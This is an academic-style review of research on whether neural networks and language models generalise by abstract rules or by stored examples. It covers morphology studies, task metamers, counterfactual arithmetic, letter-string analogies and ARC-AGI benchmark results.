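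Pruthi and colleagues varied how many test combinations had such an equivalent in the training data. For transformers that gave their answers directly, accuracy rose from near zero when no test combination had one to roughly 80% when all did. In a second language, where practically every combination gives a different result, these transformers got no new combinations right. Transformers that learned to write out each function's result in turn were almost perfect on new combinations of the same length, but did worse when functions appeared in unfamiliar positions.

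No two of Redhardt and colleagues' tasks gave the same results, so exact equivalents can't explain why their networks succeeded. The more likely reason is that their modules are added together in one step, whereas each function in a chain needs the result of the one before it. Redhardt and colleagues also gave credit for nearly correct answers, while Pruthi and colleagues counted only exact ones. Networks can therefore learn to combine parts, but how well they do it depends on the kind of combination and on whether they can write out intermediate steps. The failures of transformers that answer directly are weak evidence about reasoning models, which can write out these steps.

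Pretrained models also benefited from equivalent examples. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to predict the output of computer programs. The model improved substantially on new programs if the training set contained other programs that did the same job, and only a little if it didn't. Broad data may therefore improve composition both by showing each part in more contexts and by leaving fewer combinations that are really new.

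### Relations between sentences

English poses a further difficulty because its grammar is not fully known and a learner has to learn the general categories along with the words. For example, speakers know that whatever can be the object of an active sentence can usually be the subject of the passive, so someone who hears "She sprayed the blick on the wall" will not be surprised by "The blick was sprayed on the wall."

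In 2023, Wilson, Petty and Frank tested whether pretrained language models that learned an invented noun in one context could then predict it in a related one. The models did well when pretraining had included both contexts, as with the active and passive of "spray". They did so by giving the new noun a representation close to those of words with similar meanings. A model that represents "blick" like "paint" can predict where "blick" occurs in passive sentences from where "paint" occurs, without a general rule about passives.

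The models failed on verbs whose active and passive forms they had not seen in pretraining, where only the general relation could help. They then tended to follow word order, as if a noun that comes before the verb in one sentence should also come before it in the other. This surface pattern gives the wrong answer for passives, where the object moves to the front. The models had apparently learned categories of nouns but not a relation between active and passive that holds for any verb.

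### New nouns and remembered ones

A model that seems to follow grammatical rules might instead produce correct grammar through similarity to words it knows. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) looked for a part of English where rules and similarity lead to different predictions. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ness" or "-ity". Adjectives in "-ish" nearly always take "-ness", as in "selfishness", and those in "-able" mostly take "-ity". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either.

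They used GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, and 50 invented adjectives for each of the four endings. They checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occurred in the training text. They then fitted two simpler models to the words in that text. One extracts rules, such as "use -ity after -tive". The other, an exemplar model, stores all the known words and chooses the ending most common among words similar to the new one. The table shows how often the better version of each model made the same choice as GPT-J.

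| Ending | Invented adjective | Rules | Stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

For "pepulative", the rule model picks "-ity". GPT-J and the exemplar model that counts every occurrence of a word prefer "-ness", probably because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. This example makes the evidence for stored examples look stronger than it is. The rule and exemplar models did equally well on the regular endings, and the difference between them for "-ive" was not statistically significant. The exemplar model did clearly better only for "-ous".

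A second test concerns words in GPT-J's training data. If GPT-J formed "selfishness" by a rule, the word's frequency should not matter. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones for all ten endings they examined, even the most regular. They conclude that it uses no rule for any of them. The result shows that GPT-J has memorized individual words, but a network that combined a rule with memorized words would also be affected by word frequency. One would expect a good compressor of text to combine the two.

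The comparison with people is stronger evidence against abstraction. When 22 English speakers chose nouns for the same adjectives, their choices were closest to those of an exemplar model that counts each distinct word once. GPT-J seems to count every occurrence, so a single common word can outweigh many rare ones. It agreed with the majority of people on 63% of the "-ive" adjectives and 50% of the "-ous" ones. GPT-4, though much more capable, agreed on only 44% and 40%. Counting how many words follow a pattern, regardless of how often each occurs, is itself a step of abstraction, and on this evidence more training did not lead to it.

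### Classes of verbs early in training

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion by studying a model as it learns. They took 450 copies of a small GPT-2, saved at different points in pretraining, and compared what each predicted after different verbs. After "gave … to the", a likely continuation is a recipient, such as "family", while after "went to the" it is a place, such as "airport". If the model starts from stored examples, it should learn what follows each individual verb before classes of verbs emerge. If it starts from categories, the classes should separate first.

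They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for two verbs differ. It is 0 for identical predictions and at most 1 bit. If the model assigns "family" a probability of 80% and "airport" 20% for one verb, and the reverse for another, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. They then tested whether verbs were closer to their own class than to the other.

Verbs of giving and verbs of motion separated as classes about 50 training steps before the verbs within each class began to differ. Two other classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", separated at the same time as the verbs within them. Differences between individual verbs never came first. They did in a comparison model that only counted the words near each verb, so the order was not simply a property of the text.

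Jian and Manning found similar results for verbs that need an object and for relative clauses. But the categories were not fully general. The model learned relative clauses separately for different classes of verb, at around step 950 for verbs like "meet" and around step 1,900 for verbs like "give".

They take this as evidence that abstraction drives learning. Another explanation is that patterns shared by 35 verbs appear in far more examples than the habits of one verb, so a network that uses the same weights for all verbs would probably learn the shared patterns first. The comparison model could not show such an effect because it kept a separate record for each verb, and it also differs from Hofmann and colleagues' exemplar model, in which similar words influence each other from the start. The result is therefore evidence against learning word by word, but less clearly against generalisation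 from similar examples.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Jian and Manning examined the order in which a model learns, while Hofmann and colleagues examined how a finished model makes its choices. A model could easily learn broad categories first and then learn so much about individual words that this knowledge decides the doubtful cases. GPT-2's verbs also kept moving apart within their classes until training ended at step 400,000. The choice between "-ity" and "-ness" also depends unusually heavily on the individual word, whereas the difference between giving and going applies to whole classes of verbs. Running the noun test on copies of one model saved during training would show whether it begins with a general preference for each ending. Jian and Manning suggest studying "-ness" in future work.

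### Removing a construction from the training text

Neither study controlled the model's training data. Filtered-corpus experiments do, and still use natural language. Researchers delete every sentence that contains a certain construction, train a new model on the remaining text, and test whether it has learned the construction anyway. If it has, it must have generalised from other sentences, because the training text contained no examples of the construction.

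In 2024, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text of transformers. The construction is rare and looks irregular, since "a" normally can't go with a plural noun. The models were trained on about as much text as a person might encounter while growing up, and they still scored the correct phrase higher than altered versions such as "a five beautiful days". Further filtering suggested that they had generalised from related phrases such as "a few days", which also combine "a" with a plural. When the training text did contain the construction, models learned it better from examples with more varied words, much as the image generators did better with more combinations.

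This is good evidence that a plain network can go beyond the constructions it has seen, even with far less training text than commercial models use. It does not settle the dispute over rules and examples, because a model could get from "a few days" to "a beautiful five days" either by analogy or by treating a stretch of days as a single unit. Better prediction is not a reliable sign of better generalisation here. Patil and colleagues, also in 2024, filtered out a wide range of constructions and trained both transformers and older recurrent networks. The transformers predicted text better, but the two types did about equally well on the missing constructions.

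## Telling a rule apart from the patterns that accompany it

Examples that follow a rule also share statistical patterns. If every picture in a set shows a pyramid of red tiles, red tiles mostly have red neighbours, and a learner can use patterns like this to guess well on new pyramids without having the concept of a pyramid. Researchers can separate the rule from the patterns by making test items that have the same statistics but don't follow the rule. They can also keep the rule and change the symbols, numbers or conventions that usually go with it. A learner that relies on the rule should do worse when the rule is missing, and about as well as before when only the familiar details change.

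### Boards with the statistics but not the rule

Kumar and colleagues call these test items task metamers. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. They used the tile game mentioned earlier, in which players uncover the red tiles on a seven-by-seven board and try to avoid the blue ones.

The boards follow eight rules. Four go back to *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on what simple neural networks find difficult: a shape and its copy, a symmetric pattern, a rectangle and a connected figure. The other four are trees, pyramids, crosses and zigzags. For each rule, Kumar and colleagues made look-alike boards as follows:

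1. They trained a small network to predict the colour of one hidden tile from the other 48. It was usually right at least 95% of the time.
2. They started a new board with every tile red or blue at random.
3. They hid one tile, had the network estimate the probability that it was red, and coloured it by a random draw with that probability.
4. They did the same for every other tile in random order, and repeated the whole round 20 times.

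This procedure is called Gibbs sampling. If the network gives a hidden tile a 90% chance of being red, the tile turns red nine times out of ten, and its new colour then affects the predictions for the other tiles. The board gradually changes from noise into something like a pyramid or a cross, although the procedure includes no explicit description of either shape. The researchers compared the look-alikes with the originals by counting red and blue tiles, neighbouring pairs of the same colour, and matching groups of three. The counts matched, apart from some differences for pyramids and symmetric patterns.

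Eight hundred people each played 24 boards of a single kind. The artificial agents were recurrent networks that learned by reinforcement over two million games on one kind of board and then played new boards of that kind. On average, people did better on the rule-made boards, and the agents did better on the look-alikes. People beat the agents on seven of the eight kinds of rule-made board. The agents beat people on seven of the eight kinds of look-alike, although the average difference across all eight was not significant.

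Individual moves support the same conclusion. On a half-finished pyramid, an agent clicked below the base, where every tile is blue, while most people kept filling in the base. On a board with a copied shape, half of the people chose a tile that had to be red because of the copy, and the agent clicked nowhere near it. However, the agents did better on real rectangles and crosses than on the look-alikes, so they had apparently learned some of the rules. Three other network designs, including a transformer, also did better on the look-alikes overall.

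### Why the agents may have preferred the look-alikes

The look-alikes came from a neural network, so they may contain the kind of pattern that neural networks learn easily. They also still follow the rule to the extent that the network learned it. For example, if the network had always predicted a tile on a symmetric board from its mirror image, sampling from it would have produced symmetric boards. The agents also had two million games of practice, while the people had none. Comparing each group's results on the two kinds of board is therefore safer than comparing people's scores with the agents'.

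None of these agents had broad pretraining. They had seen only their own boards, while the people had seen pyramids and crosses all their lives. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple network might learn to abstract if trained on large-scale data.

A follow-up experiment came a little closer to testing this. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) had people generate four-by-four boards by Gibbs sampling. Each person chose the colour of one covered tile so that the board would follow a very simple rule, and the next person received the result with another tile covered. The researchers then made look-alikes with a network, as before. An agent trained only on the boards made by people still did better on the look-alikes.

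They then also trained the agent to predict how RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, represented a written description of the board. When people had written the descriptions, the agent improved on the boards made by people and got worse on the look-alikes, as one would expect of a human player. When the descriptions only listed the row and column of every red tile, the agent improved on both kinds of board and still did slightly better on the look-alikes.

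The same RoBERTa processed both sets of descriptions, so its pretraining can't explain the difference. People used concepts such as "U shape", which made their descriptions shorter. Short computer programs with reusable parts had a similar effect without any natural language. Broad pretraining may therefore help partly because the text people write contains their abstractions.

### Riddles without a trick

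The closest equivalent for large pretrained models uses riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation.

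They tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Real riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about nine out of ten wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had invented a trick. Memorizing the original riddles seems to be part of the reason. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word for up to 43% of the riddles. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

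This result is easier to interpret than the tile game's, because the altered riddles are simpler than the originals for anyone who reads them carefully, so greater difficulty can't explain why the models did worse. Expecting a trick may be reasonable, since questions of this form nearly always have one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that a model that expects a trick still hasn't checked whether the question needs one. But the models had to answer without extended reasoning and explain their answers in one sentence, which gave them little opportunity to check. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually took the altered riddles literally and was right on 91% of all items.

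### Familiar tasks under other rules

The opposite kind of control keeps the procedure but changes the conditions under which people normally use it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands carrying can add in both base 9 and base 10. To add 35 and 46 in base 9, one starts with 5 + 6, which is eleven, or one nine and two ones, so one writes 2 and carries 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82, compared with 81 in base 10.

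Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords for a retuned guitar. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

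A model might also fail because it misunderstood the instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question about each altered condition, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (20). A model that answers this correctly has at least taken the change into account.

A drop in accuracy is easy to misread. Suppose that a model remembers the answers to a share m of ordinary problems and works out the rest by a rule that gives the right answer with probability r. On altered problems it has only the rule. Its scores are

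ordinary: m + (1 − m) r  
altered: r

With m = 0.9 and r = 0.6, the model scores 96% on ordinary problems and 60% on altered ones, a drop of 36 points. A model that had no rule and remembered 36% of the answers would also drop 36 points, from 36% to zero. So the drop shows that familiarity contributed to the ordinary score, but the altered score is a better guide to how well the model can use the rule.

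The altered score is also an imperfect measure of abstraction. Base 9 may be harder even for someone who adds by the rule, since most people would be slower and make more mistakes in it. Wu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing bases close to ten, along with base 16. A high score doesn't prove abstraction, because the web contains some base-9 arithmetic and a good deal in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use. They chose both common and uncommon bases partly to see how much this exposure affects scores.

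Wrong answers provide further evidence. If a model gives 81 for 35 + 46 in base 9, it has used ordinary addition, but if it gives 72, it has probably failed to carry. *MatheMagic* (2025) measures this by teaching models changed arithmetic through examples and counting how often their answers would be correct in ordinary arithmetic. Weaker models kept giving such answers even after many examples. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily remove this tendency. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) took two small models trained this way and tested them on problems whose premises contradict known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion.

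### The dispute over letter strings

Hofstadter's letter-string puzzles became the main test for this kind of control. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students puzzles such as "abcd becomes abce, so what does ijkl become?" Harder versions doubled the letters, reversed their order or replaced them with numbers. GPT-3 was given no examples beyond the puzzle itself, and it did better than the average student on most types. The researchers concluded that it had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

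Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that such puzzles might resemble material on the web. In their *Response* (2023), they shuffled the alphabet and used steps of two letters instead of one, and GPT-3 did poorly on these versions.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, or used a list of symbols instead, and showed the new order with every puzzle. If "b" and "u" trade places, the alphabet begins "a u c d e", and the successor of "a" is "u". On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy hardly changed with the alphabet, but the accuracy of three GPT models fell sharply, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. Both people and models did badly on the hardest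 puzzles with every alphabet, with people solving 26% and GPT-4 20%, so those puzzles are little help in measuring abstraction.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) reply to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. Webb and colleagues argue that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to count badly. They let GPT-4 write and run programs, and it usually wrote a few lines of code to look up the positions without being told to. In one puzzle the last letter moved from position 15 to position 17, and GPT-4 correctly moved the last letter of the new string by two as well.

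With code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 puzzles, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. Without code it did much worse. With code, 46% of its errors followed a valid rule other than the intended one, as did 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study. For example, sorting the letters turns "adcbe" into "abcde", but so does swapping the second and fourth letters. A second shuffled alphabet, which had never been published, gave nearly the same results, so GPT-4 had not simply seen the answers.

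The reply shows that GPT-4 could find and apply the rule once it had the positions, but not that counting was the only obstacle. GPT-4 with code could first reason at length in writing, which might have helped by itself, while GPT-4 without code had to give only the answer. The models Lewis and Mitchell tested could also usually name the next or previous letter in a new alphabet when asked directly, and many of the simple puzzles require little more than that.

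Lewis and Mitchell's results on another task are harder to explain by counting. In a digit matrix, the solver fills the gap in a grid of numbers, such as 2 3 4, 3 4 5, 4 5 and a blank. Webb and colleagues invented these puzzles for their original study, in which GPT-3 also beat people. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025) confirmed the main effects with Mixtral, an open model. Lewis and Mitchell changed the puzzles in two ways.

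| Digit matrices | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Blank in a random position | 77.1% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 handled unfamiliar symbols as well as people did, at least in puzzles that don't depend on the order of the digits. But it did much worse when the blank was not always at the end, even though it could locate the blank in each of the nine positions in a simple example. It had apparently learned to continue a pattern better than to fill in a blank elsewhere in it.

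### Children and unfamiliar alphabets

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave analogy puzzles made of very short letter strings to 42 Dutch schoolchildren aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. Each attempted five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then the same kinds of puzzle in Greek letters and in an invented alphabet of symbols. The researchers told the children that these were "secret code" letters. The table gives the share of correct answers.

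| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion weights) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models matched or beat the children in the familiar alphabet, but all four did worse than the children with symbols. The children were not especially good at the puzzles, but they did equally well when the alphabet changed. The models sometimes copied a letter literally, answering "gc" where "gi" continues the pattern, which neither the children nor the adults did. The children's wrong answers tended to be further from the right one than the models' were.

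Stevenson and colleagues also tested the counting explanation by asking the models which letter or symbol comes one or two places before or after another. All the models had more trouble with two places than with one, which may explain their errors in puzzles with a step of two. But Claude 3.5 answered these questions about equally well in all three alphabets, and it still did worse on the analogies when the alphabet changed. So it could count through an unfamiliar alphabet but often failed to use this ability in a puzzle.

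Another check tested one rule at a time. The models had no difficulty doubling symbols, which requires no knowledge of their order, but they often failed to replace a symbol with the previous one. The models could therefore identify a change in one string and make the same change in another, which supports Webb and colleagues on the narrow question of analogy. Stevenson and colleagues conclude instead that the models' concept of an alphabet is too closely tied to familiar alphabets. Both conclusions can be true, since carrying over a change and treating any ordered list as an alphabet are separate abstractions.

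The comparison has limits. Each person solved only five puzzles per alphabet, and the models saw the names of the Greek letters, not the letters. More importantly, the researchers limited the models' answers to ten tokens, which left no room to write out any reasoning, while the children could think for as long as they liked.

Later work on smaller models finds a similar dependence on familiar order. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights becomes less accurate as the alphabet departs further from the usual one. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small models largely solved successor puzzles in the ordinary alphabet after two examples, but did worse on predecessor puzzles. One of them, a Gemma model, always got the unchanged last letter right, but got the new first letter right only 23.6%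 of the time. Text usually runs through the alphabet forwards, so a model that relies on familiar sequences would be expected to have more trouble with predecessors. But children also had the most trouble with the predecessor puzzle, so the difficulty is not unique to networks.

### Which gaps remain in reasoning models

Neither Lewis and Mitchell nor Stevenson and colleagues tested reasoning models. A model that writes out its working can number the letters of a new alphabet before it starts, much as GPT-4 did with code. Shuffled alphabets therefore probably cause current reasoning models little trouble, but this would need a direct test. Even if the models succeeded, that would not show that pretraining alone gave them a concept of order that works for any list.

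Models' tendency to give a remembered solution to a changed problem has been more persistent. When *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) slightly changed the conditions of elementary school problems, scores fell by more than 50% on average, and often by more than 60% for the best models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The reasoning models did better than ordinary models on the original problems but no better on the changed ones, so longer reasoning did not help them detect the change. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same tendency in all eleven leading models it tested on slightly altered logic puzzles.

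Two findings suggest that this is a weakness of particular models more than a fixed limit. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, models that scored higher on the original problems also tended to score higher on the changed ones (correlation 0.72). A year later, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles correctly even without extended reasoning, though the other eight models still treated more than a third of them as trick questions. The riddle study does not show how many of those mistakes extended reasoning would have prevented, and developers have since released stronger models.

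Models can also follow rules that conflict with what is common in their training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave several models written descriptions of fictional languages with rare or unknown combinations of features. Following common patterns would often have led to the wrong answer, but the models' responses shifted toward the described rules, and some translations matched a complex answer key exactly. Results varied between models, and a shift in the right direction is weaker evidence than a correct translation. Still, a model that relied only on common surface patterns should not have produced these results. Because the rules were given in words, the models only had to apply them, not infer them from examples.

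## Learning a new rule from a few examples: the ARC tests

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) requires a solver to work out a rule from examples, not just apply one stated in a prompt. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, then a new "before" grid for which the solver must produce the "after". Case and Danger point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that every puzzle has its own rule, so programmers can't write the rules into a system in advance. A few pairs are also too little data for ordinary deep learning.

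In one puzzle, the grids contain a green line, a red line and some walls. The hidden rule is to extend the green line until it meets the red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. The path differs from grid to grid, so a solver can't simply copy it from an example. It helps to see the green cells as a single moving object and the walls as obstacles.

Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only "core knowledge", which nearly all people share. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, lists the parts of this knowledge: objects that persist and collide, simple geometry such as symmetry and being inside something, intuitive physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the foundation, which runs the tests. People already have this core knowledge when they take the test, but a network has to get it from its training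 data. A low score can therefore mean that a network lacks the concept of an object, even if it is good at finding rules.

There are now three versions:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Pairs of grids | Pairs of grids | Games on a grid |
| The solver must find | A rule | Usually several rules that work together | The rules, the effect of each control and the goal |
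| Typical time for people | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes per game |

ARC Prize publishes some puzzles and games and keeps the rest hidden. It tests commercial models on a set it calls "semi-private" because the puzzles have to pass through the companies' servers. It keeps a fully private set for contests where programs run offline. Scores on the public puzzles are less reliable because the answers are on the web.

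### Scores on the grid puzzles

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). Between those years, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. *ARC-AGI-2* notes that the best score by any method was still only about 34%. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, reached about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations.

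However, GPT-4o could do more than its 5% score showed. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, the model wrote about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, and a filter selected those that reproduced the example pairs. This method solved 50% of a public test set. People don't solve the puzzles this way, but 8,000 random programs would almost never include a correct one, so GPT-4o must already have had a strong bias towards plausible rules. It still needed the filter to tell which rule was right.

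In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called for people to update their intuitions about what AI can do. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version trained without them for comparison.

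Scores fell again with ARC-AGI-2 and then recovered within two years. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% in late 2025 and that a system from the company Poetiq scored 54% at less than half the cost per puzzle. In February 2026, the company Symbolica reported in *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 combined with 350 lines of Python scored 85.28% on the public puzzles.

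The contest on the private puzzles is harder in one respect, because it limits computing power. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives the limit as 12 hours on four L4 graphics processors for 120 puzzles, which excludes the largest models. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Three other teams passed 85%.

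### How the contest systems were trained

The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, used a pretrained language model with 4 billion weights and trained it further on synthetic puzzles. The runners-up, the ARChitects, fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a pretrained model that fills in masked tokens. NVARC also used test-time training, which had produced the winning 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) studies this method in small networks. It works roughly as follows:

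1. The program makes variants of a puzzle, for example by rotating the grids or swapping colours.
2. It trains a copy of the network on the example pairs, whose answers it knows.
3. The copy completes the new grid in each variant. The program reverses the rotations and colour swaps, and combines the results into a ranked list of answers.
4. The program discards the copy and begins the next puzzle with the original weights.

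The network thus forms the new rule partly through gradient training, and not only through in-context learning.

Faisal attributes the gains of 2026 to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but doesn't describe how Chen trained the winning system. The 91.25% score is therefore not evidence for or against broad pretraining until someone analyzes the system's components, which is possible because all the winning solutions are open source.

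Training on more puzzles does not always raise a model's score. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes work on NVARC's model for the 2026 contest. One version was trained on real puzzles and almost 192,000 synthetic examples. It scored 28.61%, about three points below the average of another version.

### Solvers without broad pretraining

If broad pretraining were necessary for finding rules, networks that have seen nothing but ARC puzzles should fail. They don't, at least on ARC-AGI-1:

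| Solver | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Only the puzzle it is solving | 20–34% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC and similar puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Simplified Tiny Recursive Model | ARC and similar puzzles | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| mvakde's transformer | ARC and similar puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | Nothing (no neural network) | – | 13.3% |

The Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million weights and runs the same small network repeatedly to improve its answer. Its paper won ARC Prize's 2025 best paper award, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) raised its scores a little. The recursion may not matter much, because mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got about the same result with an eight-layer transformer. The transformer's 44% is nearly nine times what GPT-4o scored without extra search. Training it from scratch and running it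 on all the puzzles took an hour and a half on one graphics card and cost 67 cents.

But these networks had advantages that a language model lacks. According to mvakde, every concept in the test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so the networks could learn core knowledge from ideal material. The transformer also trained on the example pairs of all the test puzzles together. When it learned each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20%.

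The design also contributed. Replacing the transformer's three-dimensional encoding of positions with the one-dimensional kind that suits text lowered the score to 24%. So did removing the "per-task embedding", a set of numbers the network learns separately for each puzzle. The result is therefore only partly a success for plain architectures. mvakde also objects to calling the Tiny Recursive Model a network of 7 million weights, because it has over 100 million more in such embeddings, which makes it somewhat like a lookup table.

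AlexNot, the symbolic solver by Case and Danger, looks for short programs that reproduce the example pairs. Its evolutionary search changes and recombines programs, guided by hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. It did better than the small networks in the table, but Case and Danger had supplied the core knowledge that a network has to learn. Combined with NVARC's system, it reached 31.53%, well above NVARC's own winning score, so the two probably solve partly different puzzles.

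On ARC-AGI-2, NVARC's pretrained system was about three times as accurate as the small networks. This suggests that broad pretraining helps when several rules interact, though NVARC's model was also hundreds of times larger and had far more synthetic puzzles to learn from. Faisal reports that by December 2026, a 76-million-weight network trained from scratch had scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, higher than NVARC's winning score the year before.

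### Practice on similar puzzles

*ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to distrust large models' high scores on the first two versions of the test. The hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, and a computer can check any proposed answer. A company could therefore have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the successful solutions. The hidden puzzles would then resemble ones the model had trained on, so the transfer gap would be small.

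The paper's evidence is a line in Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning where the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, so ARC puzzles were clearly in the model's training data. This is expected, since the public puzzles have been online since 2019, and the evidence doesn't show how much of the score depended on them.

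mvakde goes further and argues that language models have learned to solve ARC puzzles, not to reason abstractly. If models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 had a general ability, they should also have done well on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the newer puzzles take people about ten times as long. A general reasoner could also have solved the easy ones and failed the hard ones.

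### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to be harder to prepare for. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and the later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

The designers used a form of the compression argument to keep the games distinct. If one program can play two games and is less than half as long as two separate programs, the games share too much structure.

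The score depends on how many actions a player needs, and reasoning between actions is free. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. For a game with L levels of which the player completes the first k, the score is

[1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + k·eₖ] / [1 + 2 + … + L], where eₗ = min(1.15, (hₗ / aₗ)²).

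Here hₗ is the human baseline for level l and aₗ is the number of actions the player took on it. Later levels have more weight, and the score can't exceed what the player would get by matching the baseline on every completed level.

Suppose a game has six levels with a baseline of 20 actions each, and a model completes three of them in 20, 40 and 10 actions. The values of e are 1, 0.25 and 1.15 (the cap, since the square would be 4). The score is (1 + 0.5 + 3.45) / 21, or 23.6%. A model that finishes the whole game but always needs twice the baseline gets only 25%. A model can therefore succeed at much of a game and still score low. A score of 100% is well above ordinary human play, as OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

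In March 2026 the best model scored 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often the models noticed what an action did but didn't turn this into a rule of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its sixth step that one action rotates a container and another pours paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container before pouring.

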